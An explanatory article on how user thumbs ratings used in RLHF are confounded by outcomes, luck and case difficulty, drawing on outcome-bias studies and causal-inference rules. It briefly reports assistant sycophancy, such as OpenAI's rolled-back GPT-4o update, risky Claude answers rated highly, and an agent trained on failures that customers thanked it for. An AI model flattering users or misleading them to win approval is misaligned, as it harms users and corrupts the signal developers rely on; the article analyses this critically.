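# Training AI systems on user ratings that are confounded by outcomes

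## How user ratings become a training signal

AI assistants often ask users to rate their answers, usually with a thumbs up or down, and several companies train their models on these ratings. A rating reflects both how the assistant behaved and how things turned out for the user afterwards, and one can be good when the other is bad. Suppose two travellers ask an assistant whether ninety minutes is enough to change planes at the same airport. Both are told that ninety minutes is normally plenty and that there is a later flight if something goes wrong. One catches the connection and presses thumbs up. The other lands late because of a thunderstorm, spends the night in an airport hotel and presses thumbs down. The advice was sound both times, but the company's records now contain the same exchange twice with opposite labels, and they don't include the storm that explains the difference.

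### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

User ratings usually change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one, which Lambert argues in *Preference Data* is far easier than producing one.

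The work starts with collection. Somebody writes a request, the model produces one or more answers, and a person judges them. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a given answer. It is often a language model itself, with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, and once fitted it can score millions of answers that no human will ever read. In the last step the assistant generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

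$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. π is the assistant in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference copy saved at or near the start of that training, and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to different answers. The number β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on answers resembling the ones people judged. Without it, training tends to produce peculiar answers that the reward model scores too highly.

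No person takes part in that last step. If the reward model gives an answer a higher score because of a good outcome that the weather caused, training still pushes the assistant towards that answer.

How the reward model gets its numbers depends on what people gave it. When they compared two answers to one request, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

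$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons.

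The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both changes nothing. If a request's difficulty raises or lowers the score of every answer by the same amount, it doesn't affect a paired comparison. For example, a forty-minute connection in January makes all advice about it look worse, including both answers being compared.

A thumb comes with no second answer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the social chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, set out the simpler loss that suits it. Let *s* be 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 if not:

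$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[s\log\sigma(r(x,y))+(1-s)\log(1-\sigma(r(x,y)))\big]$$

With enough data, the predicted probability approaches the share of similar exchanges that received a thumbs up. For the two travellers that share is one half, so a reward model fitted to them alone would give sound advice an even chance of approval. The request's effect on the rating does not cancel out here, so the reward model has to infer from the data how much of a low approval rate is due to the request and how much to the answer. If the assistant has mostly given one style of answer to hard requests and another to easy ones, the data may not be enough to separate these effects.

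Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on yes-or-no labels. The best known is *KTO* (2024), which assumes that these labels are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, so a developer can collect enough of them to make up for the smaller amount of information in each. It matched or beat a standard comparison-based method, even on comparison data broken up into single labels. One proposed explanation is that the method in effect discards labels that contradict each other. This would help where luck caused the contradiction, but it can also remove hard examples that the assistant needed to learn from.

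### Paid raters and users

Much of the data used in RLHF comes from paid raters, who see two answers side by side, follow written guidelines, and mark a preference on a scale of perhaps five or eight points. Developers typically reduce this rating to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert notes that the winner need not be correct, only preferred to the other answer, so a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong. The judgements are also fairly noisy. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of chatbot replies, the reward models they trained agreed with one randomly chosen annotator about 60 per cent of the time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models matched their verdict about 71 per cent of the time.

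Unlike a user, a paid rater judges travel advice without taking the trip, so the traveller's luck can't affect the rating. For the same reason, the rater may not notice when confident, well-written advice fails half the people who follow it.

Users, by contrast, usually see one answer and may have to live with the consequences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for using their feedback because expert annotators work from guidelines that may not match what everyday users care about. That is a fair complaint, and users often also know whether the answer worked. Some products let users compare outputs, as ChatGPT has done with pairs of answers and the image generator Midjourney does with sets of pictures. More commonly, users rate a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

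### What each kind of signal can record

| Signal | Can record | Cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one message | How strongly, why, or whether the answer or its result prompted it |
| Stars | Degrees of approval | A common scale (one person's three is another's four), or the reason |
| Emoji reactions | Warmth or delight at that moment | Whether the answer was right |
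| Copying or accepting text | An intention to use it | Whether it worked once in use |
| Follow-up messages | What was wrong, in the user's own words | Errors the user has not noticed, and the views of people who simply leave |

Users rarely give explicit signals. Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1 per cent of the messages from Meta's assistant. To train a reward model, they assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and labelled the rest 0. The 0 label therefore includes users who disliked the answer, users who liked it but didn't react, and users who didn't know they could long-press a message to react. The hearts were also concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often used them to say goodbye.

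Timing also distorts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nie and colleagues found that users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and rate the concrete answer that follows. The credit goes to whichever message was on screen when the user felt helped.

Copying is the least publicly documented of these signals. The closest documented signal is accepting a suggestion in a code editor. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes how GitHub's Copilot scored possible suggestions with a small statistical model, apparently to predict whether the user would accept them. The model's eleven inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Both are fixed before the new suggestion exists, so if they help predict acceptance, then acceptance partly reflects the user and the task.

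Follow-up messages hold the most information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asked for YES or NO, got a full sentence, and replied "I said YES or NO only", which identifies the exact fault. Such complaints are common. *PersonaForge* (2026) found explicit error reports in 38.7 per cent of conversations longer than one turn with AI agents, which run commands and edit files for the user. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 chatbot conversations, and more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Very little of it was praise, and the praise could mislead, because in one of their two datasets much of it came from people encouraging the model to break its own rules. Extracting the signal automatically is also hard. Liu and colleagues prompted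 a language model to find the feedback. It caught 36 per cent of it, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. When they trained models on the results, scores improved on a benchmark of short questions but not on a harder one.

Even a model that reads users' messages perfectly can't learn from them about failures the users haven't noticed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) demonstrated this limit with simulated customers. A small model worked as a customer-service agent by day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the customer's reaction. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't check whether the agent had done what it promised. The judging model read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the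 customer had said thank you. Real customers may be less polite, but they can't report failures they don't know about either.

### Separating conduct from what happened next

The *outcome* is what happened to the user after acting on the system's output, or after the system acted for them. It depends on conduct, case difficulty and luck. *Conduct* is what the system said and did, judged by what it could have known at the time. *Case difficulty* means the features of the request, fixed before the system responds, that make a good result more or less likely, such as a short connection or travel in a stormy month. *Luck* is everything else that affects the outcome, such as a storm arriving at four o'clock instead of six. The user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually reflects all three together.

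Statisticians distinguish confounders from mediators. A *confounder* influences both which response somebody got and how they rated it, so the two are linked without one causing the other. A *mediator* is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Take a woman who goes to work by bus, except on days when she leaves home late and calls a taxi. Her diary shows more late arrivals on taxi days, although the taxi is faster every time. Leaving late is the confounder, since it affects both her choice of transport and her arrival time. The shorter ride is a mediator, since it is how the taxi gets her to work sooner. To find out how much taxis help, she should compare taxi and bus on days when she left at the same hour. If she compared only rides that took equally long, she would wrongly conclude that taxis make no difference, because she would have excluded the time they save.

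Case difficulty can confound ratings in this way. If an assistant answers hard requests carefully and easy ones quickly, its careful answers may lead to more bad outcomes, and so get more bad ratings, even if care helps in every case. The outcome is a mediator to the extent that the assistant's conduct produced it, since good advice earns good ratings partly by helping users get what they want, such as catching a flight. Luck is neither a confounder nor a mediator. It comes after the answer and doesn't affect which answer the user got, so its effect averages out over many ratings, provided lucky and unlucky users are equally likely to leave one.

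Psychologists distinguish two biases that people often confuse. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by its result even when everything the decision-maker knew is available. The stranded traveller shows it if she rereads the advice, agrees that ninety minutes is normally plenty, and still marks it down. *Hindsight bias* is misremembering how predictable an event was, as she does if she now believes anyone could have seen the storm coming. In the first experiment on hindsight bias, in the 1970s, Ruth Beyth and Baruch Fischhoff had people estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's upcoming visits to Beijing and Moscow. When asked afterwards to recall their estimates, people remembered giving higher odds than they had to the events that happened. Attaching the weather forecast from the time of the advice to the rating form might correct hindsight bias, but it wouldn't change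 the rating of someone who accepts the forecast and still blames the advice.

### Use in deployed systems

By 2025, companies were using user feedback to help build large assistants. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs up and down as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models. OpenAI also monitors these ratings in A/B tests, which give a candidate model to randomly chosen users before general release. In April 2025 it added the ratings as an extra reward in an update that it soon rolled back because the model flattered users. At Meta, Han and colleagues added predicted heart reactions directly to the reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's social chatbots and relied mainly on trained annotators. Of the five user signals they tested, they kept thumbs up and whether the user continued chatting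 within ten minutes, and they used these only to help choose which sample answers to train on.

Others want user feedback to shape training much more directly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reported gains from training on a fixed set of past conversations and predicted major further gains if a deployed model kept learning from its own users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described such a system at Cursor. The company turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards, retrains the model, checks the new version for regressions, and can release one as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent.

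Most of that feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer background jobs, with feedback becoming rarer but "crisper" because the user will be judging a complete outcome. That feedback will be crisper about the outcome, but over a job that runs for hours, more can go right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

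## How strongly outcomes move ratings

Users who succeed received better advice, on average, than users who fail, so comparing the two groups' ratings won't show how much the outcome itself matters. To isolate the outcome's effect, researchers keep the decision the same, tell every rater what the decision-maker knew, and change only the outcome. Psychologists and economists have done this since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge doctors, gamblers and managers. Across their cases, the outcome's effect on ratings ranged from almost none to larger than the effect of the decision's quality.

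### One decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania fifteen short medical cases. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Baron and Hershey told the students to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. The students rated it on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

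Raters gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good, more than a tenth of the scale's length. The gap was negligible (−0.05) in a pair about a physician who orders a worthless test for a foot infection, but 1.23 in a pair about choosing between two imperfect tests.

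Each student rated both versions of every case, several pages apart. Many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, and 46 per cent of the pairs received identical ratings. The 0.70 is therefore probably too low for people who see only one ending, as users do.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists divide the gap between averages by the typical spread of individual ratings and call the result *d*. Here *d* was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.10 means that, nearly four times in five, someone who read about the success would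 give a higher rating than someone who read about the death.

That is a large effect, but it comes from one life-or-death scenario. Everyone in both studies knew the outcome when they rated the decision, so the results can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, ratings also varied much more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81).

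People's views on whether outcomes *should* count differed sharply between the two studies. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students, and seven said outcomes should not count. Those seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, yet each of the four had favoured successes, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the 2023 study, most participants said they should take the outcome into account, and every group averaged above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success (*d* = 0.64), though with so few people the true *d* could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 1.08.

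Some of the participants who endorsed using outcomes may have been justifying a rating they had just given, since the question came afterwards. Still, a note on the rating form saying "please ignore how things turned out" seems unlikely to help much. Outcomes affected the ratings even of students who agreed that outcomes should be ignored, and most of the online participants didn't agree with that principle.

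### Bets, and the option not taken

The students may have been reasonable to take the outcome into account. Doctors usually know more than a short description contains, and a patient's death is some evidence that the doctor missed something. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are good evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. To rule out this explanation, they had 40 people rate choices between simple bets, told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every result, and said that the person choosing had no other relevant information.

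In one case, a man can take $200 or gamble on a roulette wheel for an 80 per cent chance of $300. He cannot predict the wheel's result, so it is not evidence of how well he chose. Yet on a scale from −30 to 30, ratings of his decision to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four win/loss pairs of this kind, the average gap was 9.91 points, about a sixth of the scale.

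Ratings also depended on the option the man turned down. When he took the safe money, the raters learned what the gamble would have paid, and they rated his choice an average of 5.03 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) found the same effect with real payments. One person chose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of another, who then decided how to divide money between the chooser and a third person. Recipients blamed choosers for the lottery's result whichever option the choosers had picked. Users of an assistant also often learn how the option they rejected would have turned out. For example, someone who follows advice to book the longer connection may be waiting in the airport when the earlier flight leaves on time.

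A model by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld predicts that people who reward good results can end up rewarding the worse option if it usually pays slightly more than the better one. Suppose one lottery pays as many dollars as a die shows. A second pays a dollar more than the same die shows on rolls of one to five, and nothing on a six. The first is better because it pays $3.50 on average, against $3.33, and always pays something. But the second pays more on five rolls out of six, so choosing the first will usually look like a mistake afterwards. Collecting more ratings wouldn't average out this error.

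Outcomes can also reverse the ranking of two decision-makers. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. So the classmate who lost both times had decided better. But of the students who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

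### Employers who punish bad luck

People might judge more carefully when their judgements cost them money than when they answer a questionnaire. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) paired students as employer and worker, but identified these roles to them only by colour. The employer won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one, and the worker could use his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he had bought and how the die had landed, she could take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took.

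The employer could see how many numbers the worker bought, which was a perfect measure of his effort, so she should have ignored the die. But among workers who had bought the same amount, a losing roll added 67 cents to the average punishment. Each extra number a worker bought reduced his punishment by only 36 cents, so a losing roll increased it by nearly as much as buying two fewer numbers.

When other employers had to decide before seeing the roll, each purchase reduced the punishment by 57 cents. This suggests that knowing the outcome both adds noise to people's judgements and makes them pay less attention to conduct. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if there were no real effect.

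Using neutral judges doesn't remove the bias either. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the game and had to spend their own money to punish anyone. They punished less overall than the employers did, but gave bad luck the same weight relative to effort. A company that hires independent raters and shows them what happened to the user should expect the same bias.

Few employers tried to keep the roll from influencing them. About 90 per cent looked at it before deciding on the punishment when looking was free, and 30 per cent looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Workers better understood the roll's influence. When they controlled what the employer saw, they revealed 85 per cent of winning rolls and 46 per cent of losing ones.

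Disappointment can't be the whole reason people hold a die roll against someone, because the neutral judges had nothing to be disappointed about. Brownback and Kuhn showed another 100 people one round of a worker's session and asked them to guess how many numbers the worker bought on average over the whole session. The guesses were higher when that round had ended in a win, even among workers who had bought the same amount in it, so people seem to treat luck as a sign of character. Baron and Hershey suggest a more general reason. Judging decisions by their results works well most of the time, so people keep doing it where it doesn't apply.

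*Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that, in one investment experiment, advice that removed people's doubts about the quality of a decision also removed the outcome's effect on how they judged it, especially after bad results. But people who received this advice were more upset by bad results than those who didn't. Raters can report judgement and feeling separately on a questionnaire, but not with a thumbs-down button.

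### Floods and basketball

In October 1986 the US Army Corps of Engineers held back water at Keystone Dam in Oklahoma, hoping the rain would stop. It didn't, and the Corps had to release so much water that it caused major flooding downstream. The public was furious, although holding the water back had probably been the right decision given the information available. Mowen's *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* reports two role-playing experiments based on the episode. These are closer to a user's position than the hospital cases, because participants imagined that their own homes were below the dam.

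Mowen also varied the quality of the decision, which Baron and Hershey did not do in their medical cases. In the second experiment, with 109 adults, the manager could release water early, which would flood 300 homes for certain, or hold it, which would flood 600 if the rain continued and none if it stopped. The manager always held the water. This was a good decision when the chance of continued rain was one in three, since the expected loss was 200 homes, but a bad one when the chance was two in three and the expected loss was 400.

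People rated the good and bad decisions about the same when the rain stopped, but rated the bad decision worse when the flood came. Only the outcome significantly affected ratings of the manager's competence. Participants had understood the odds, because the odds affected what they said they would have done themselves. Similarly, in an earlier version with 85 business students, the chance of rain influenced the students' own choices but had no significant effect on how they rated the manager's.

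If users rate AI systems in the same way, praise from people who got what they wanted is weak evidence that the system behaved well. A reckless answer that happened to work would get as many thumbs up as a sound one. Complaints from people who failed would be more informative. The test described at the end of this section includes a way for developers to check this directly.

Outcomes also influence experts outside role-play, even when their jobs are at stake. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joe Price studied professional basketball coaches. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one point. Yet as Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, coaches in more than 20,000 games were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Narrow losers and narrow winners had nearly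 identical records over the five games before and the five games after. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists' published paper, reports that coaches changed their strategy more after a loss even when their team had been expected to lose.

The economists also used a purer measure of luck: how well the other team shot its free throws, which a coach can do little about because nobody is allowed to block them. When opponents made 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but it shouldn't exist. The three economists estimate that hasty changes cause each team about one extra loss a season, according to BYU News, which is published by the university where they work.

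The basketball data show that the bias persists even among experts with a strong incentive to be right. However, the coaches were judging their own decisions, and the data record line-up changes rather than ratings.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

The largest body of evidence on AI ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model checked each conversation for three ways the assistant might lead the user astray: encouraging false beliefs, such as agreeing that neighbours are spying on the user; making moral judgements on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner toxic; and taking over personal decisions, such as writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

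Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, and this held across all subjects. The language model also flagged conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, the share of thumbs up was well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they appeared to have come to believe something false.

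The study can't establish that the drop in ratings is outcome bias, where users like the advice until they see where it leads. This is mainly because of how the researchers identified harm. They couldn't observe what happened to users outside the conversation, so they relied on what users typed, and one of the main signs was regret, in remarks like "I regretted it instantly" and "you made me do stupid things". Somebody who has just typed that is unlikely to press thumbs up, so part of the drop comes from how the group was defined. The high ratings for false beliefs have the same problem, because the signs of those included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased with the conversation.

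The method also misses users who regretted sending the message but never came back to say so, and users who were glad they sent it. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may differ from other users and probably over-report both very good and very bad experiences.

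The result for false beliefs is the most useful one for anyone training on such ratings, because these users, like the simulated customers who thanked an agent for work it hadn't done, seem not to have noticed the failure. These data can't show how much a bad outcome lowers a rating once the user notices it, so measuring that requires an experiment.

### Measuring the effect on one's own product

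A developer can repeat Baron and Hershey's experiment with transcripts from its own product. In an *outcome-swap test*, comparable groups of people rate the same transcript with different endings, and the difference between the groups' ratings is the effect of the outcome.

Measuring how strongly outcomes move ratings requires transcripts that could have ended either way without any change in what the assistant did. Advice about a ninety-minute flight connection is suitable, because a storm can make the traveler miss it. A request for code often isn't, because if the program crashes, the code was probably wrong and raters can fairly mark it down. For code, the bad outcome needs an outside cause, such as a server failure that no one could have foreseen.

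Each transcript needs three versions: one with a good ending, one with a bad ending and one that stops before the outcome. Neither bypass study included the third version. Comparing the other two with it shows whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them, and ratings of the third version are the closest to immediate ratings.

Researchers should match raters on anything likely to affect their scores, such as how generous they usually are, and then assign them to versions at random. One person can rate many transcripts but must not see two endings of the same one, or they will remember their first answer, as the Pennsylvania students did. Aiyer and colleagues' check questions are also worth copying. Participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded, before they could give a rating.

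For each transcript *j*, subtract the average rating with the bad ending from the average rating with the good one. Then average these gaps over all *J* transcripts:

$$\delta_j=\bar R_j^{\,\text{good}}-\bar R_j^{\,\text{bad}},\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\delta_j,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta)=\frac{s_\delta}{\sqrt{J}}$$

With thumbs ratings, *R* is 1 for up and 0 for down, so Δ is the difference in approval rates. The last formula gives the standard error of Δ, a measure of its uncertainty, where *s*<sub>δ</sub> is the standard deviation of the gaps. For Baron and Hershey's seven pairs, Δ is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.17. Adding raters makes the estimate of each gap more precise, but testing whether the result holds for other transcripts requires adding transcripts.

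The number of ratings needed to detect an effect of outcomes depends on the size of the effect. If star ratings moved as much as in the 2023 study, fewer than 30 ratings per version would usually be enough. Thumbs carry less information, so a developer needs about 385 ratings of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in approval from 60 to 50 per cent, and somewhat more if the effect varies between transcripts. Aiyer and colleagues calculated that they needed 239 people under the original design, then aimed for about 600 because they didn't know how large the effect would be under theirs. Since ratings of failures tend to vary more, it makes sense to assign more raters to the bad endings. With the spreads in their data, the best split would be about 1.8 raters for bad endings to every 1 for good endings.

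The result is much easier to interpret if the test is run both with and without telling raters the odds, such as a note that this connection works on 95 days out of 100. Any gap that remains when raters know the odds is mostly outcome bias, while the gap without them also includes raters' changed views about how risky the advice was. Real users seldom know the odds, so the version without them is a better guide to the ratings a product will receive.

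The other addition, which follows Mowen, is to vary the advice as well as the ending. A gap of 30 points means little until there is something to compare it with. Suppose a test of sound and poor travel advice produced these approval rates, which are invented:

| | Caught the flight | Missed the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 80% | 50% |
| Poor advice | 75% | 30% |

Catching the flight raises approval by 30 points when the advice was sound and 45 points when it was poor, an average of 37.5. Sound advice raises approval by 5 points among people who caught the flight and 20 points among people who missed it, an average of 12.5. In this product, the outcome would affect ratings three times as much as the quality of the advice, and a thumbs up from someone who caught the flight would be almost no evidence that the advice was sound.

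A panel may react less strongly than users do, because its members only read about a missed flight and didn't spend the night in an airport. It is reassuring that Brownback and Kuhn's neutral judges were as biased as the employers relative to effort, but the employers had lost only a few dollars. To check, a developer can apply the idea behind the free-throw analysis to its own records. Among users who received much the same advice about similar connections, it can compare the ratings of those whose flights met unexpected storms with the ratings of those whose flights didn't. However, stranded travellers may also be more likely to leave a rating, so a difference could reflect who rated as well as what they thought. The swap test avoids this problem because everyone on the panel gives a rating, whichever ending they read.

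## Deciding which part of the outcome's influence to remove

Controlling for the outcome is often a mistake, even when an outcome-swap test shows that outcomes move a product's ratings a lot. It means comparing answers only among users for whom things turned out the same way. This removes the effect of storms, but also the credit that good advice should get for getting people onto their flights.

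### Careful and quick answers

In an invented example, an assistant handles 200 requests, half of them hard. It answers some carefully, checking details first, and others quickly. Most of the hard requests get a careful answer. Every user gives 4.5 stars after a success and 2.0 after a failure.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 80 cases, 50% succeed, average rating 3.25 | 20 cases, 30% succeed, average rating 2.75 |
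| Easy cases | 20 cases, 90% succeed, average rating 4.25 | 80 cases, 80% succeed, average rating 4.00 |
| All cases | 100 cases, 58% succeed, average rating 3.45 | 100 cases, 70% succeed, average rating 3.75 |

The careful style is rated half a star higher than the quick style in hard cases and a quarter of a star higher in easy ones. Its overall average is lower only because four-fifths of its cases were hard.

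Now suppose the developer controls for the outcome. Both styles average 4.5 among users who succeeded and 2.0 among users who failed, so they look identical. Careful answers earn better ratings here only because they produce more successes, and comparing users with the same outcome removes that entire advantage.

The result would also look very reliable. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, describes an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder and controls for it. The true effect is 10, but the analyst estimates zero with a narrow margin of error. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the data, and has to know from another source which variable causes which, or run a randomised experiment.

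### What affects what

A causal diagram represents that knowledge as variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. For user ratings, arrows run from case difficulty, conduct and luck to the outcome, and from the outcome to the rating. An arrow also runs from case difficulty to conduct, because the assistant answers hard requests differently. Another runs directly from conduct to the rating, since people may like a clear, polite answer whatever the outcome. (The invented example leaves this arrow out.) The last variable is the decision to rate, which conduct, the outcome and the user's opinion can all affect.

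Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give a rule for reading causal diagrams. To measure the full effect of conduct on ratings, an analyst should block every path between the two except those through which conduct affects the rating. The path from conduct through the outcome to the rating is one of these, so it should stay open.

The developer should remove the path through case difficulty, because difficulty affects both the style of answer and the result. Comparing careful and quick answers separately within hard and easy cases does this. Averaged over the 200 cases, careful answers then rate 0.375 stars higher. This only works if both styles occur in both kinds of case. If the assistant had answered every hard request carefully, the developer would have no quick answers to hard requests to compare them with.

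Developers should measure difficulty using only what existed before the answer. Conversation length is unsuitable because careful answers may involve more questions and failures lead to complaints, both of which make the conversation longer. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for something a mediator affects partly controls for the mediator itself, so adjusting for length would remove some of the benefit of care.

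Users can also be a source of confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the people who rate answers often wrote the requests too. For instance, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and are more likely than others to enjoy them. A reward model trained on their ratings could overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon. Assigning requests to raters at random solves this for a paid panel. Real users bring their own requests, so a developer has to record the relevant user traits or randomise the style of the answer.

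According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, difficulty rarely shifts the ratings of two answers by the same amount, so comparing answers to the same request helps less than it might seem. Care is worth twice as much in hard cases as in easy ones, so a developer who collected pairs mainly from easy cases would underestimate its value.

### A false link between care and difficulty

A developer may want to know how the assistant's manner affects ratings, apart from any effect that manner has on results. Controlling for the outcome can introduce a new error, even though it seems reasonable for this purpose.

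Suppose the assistant chose its style by tossing a coin, so that each style handled 50 hard and 50 easy cases. Careful answers would fail in 25 hard cases and 5 easy ones, and quick answers in 35 hard cases and 10 easy ones. Hard cases would then make up 83 per cent of the failures for careful answers and 78 per cent for quick ones, and 36 and 27 per cent of the successes. Both styles had the same mix of cases overall, but once the developer sorts the cases by outcome, careful answers go with harder cases among both the failures and the successes. Care prevents some failures, so when a careful answer fails, the case is more likely to have been hard.

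This matters if difficulty affects ratings directly. If people with hard requests are under more stress and rate half a star lower regardless of the outcome, careful answers will look about 0.04 stars worse among successes and 0.03 worse among failures, even though the assistant's manner didn't affect anyone's rating.

That error is small, but the same mechanism may explain a reversal in medicine that Cinelli and colleagues describe. Babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Smoking probably doesn't protect them. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for another reason, such as a birth defect, and that reason may be more dangerous than smoking.

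Controlling for difficulty as well as the outcome removes the false link only to the extent that the developer has recorded difficulty. The outcome-swap test avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the ending, so it carries no information about how hard the case was.

### Luck

Luck affects both styles equally on average, but it increases the number of ratings a developer needs. In the invented example, a developer would need about 90 hard cases of each style to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the half-star difference, so 20 quick answers to hard requests are far too few. To have the same chance of detecting the quarter-star difference, the developer would need about 200 easy cases of each style.

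Luck does cause bias if it coincides with a change in the system's behavior. If a company gives all its users a new version in the same week that storms close several airports, the new version will look worse than it is. An A/B test avoids this because the storms affect users of both versions.

When a developer knows what the luck was, it can often subtract it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of software that adjusts a mobile phone network and earns its reward by keeping down the number of customers with slow connections. That number also depends on crowds, traffic accidents and the weather. They proved that if the reward is a sum of a part the software can influence and a part it can't, removing the second part leaves the best strategy unchanged. Call the removable part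 *L* and the rest *C*. The variance of the full reward is Var(*L*) + Var(*C*) + 2Cov(*L*, *C*), so removing *L* reduces the noise only when

$$\mathrm{Var}(L)>-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,C)$$

This usually holds, but it fails when luck tends to offset the rest of the reward, because removing luck then exposes variation that luck had been canceling out.

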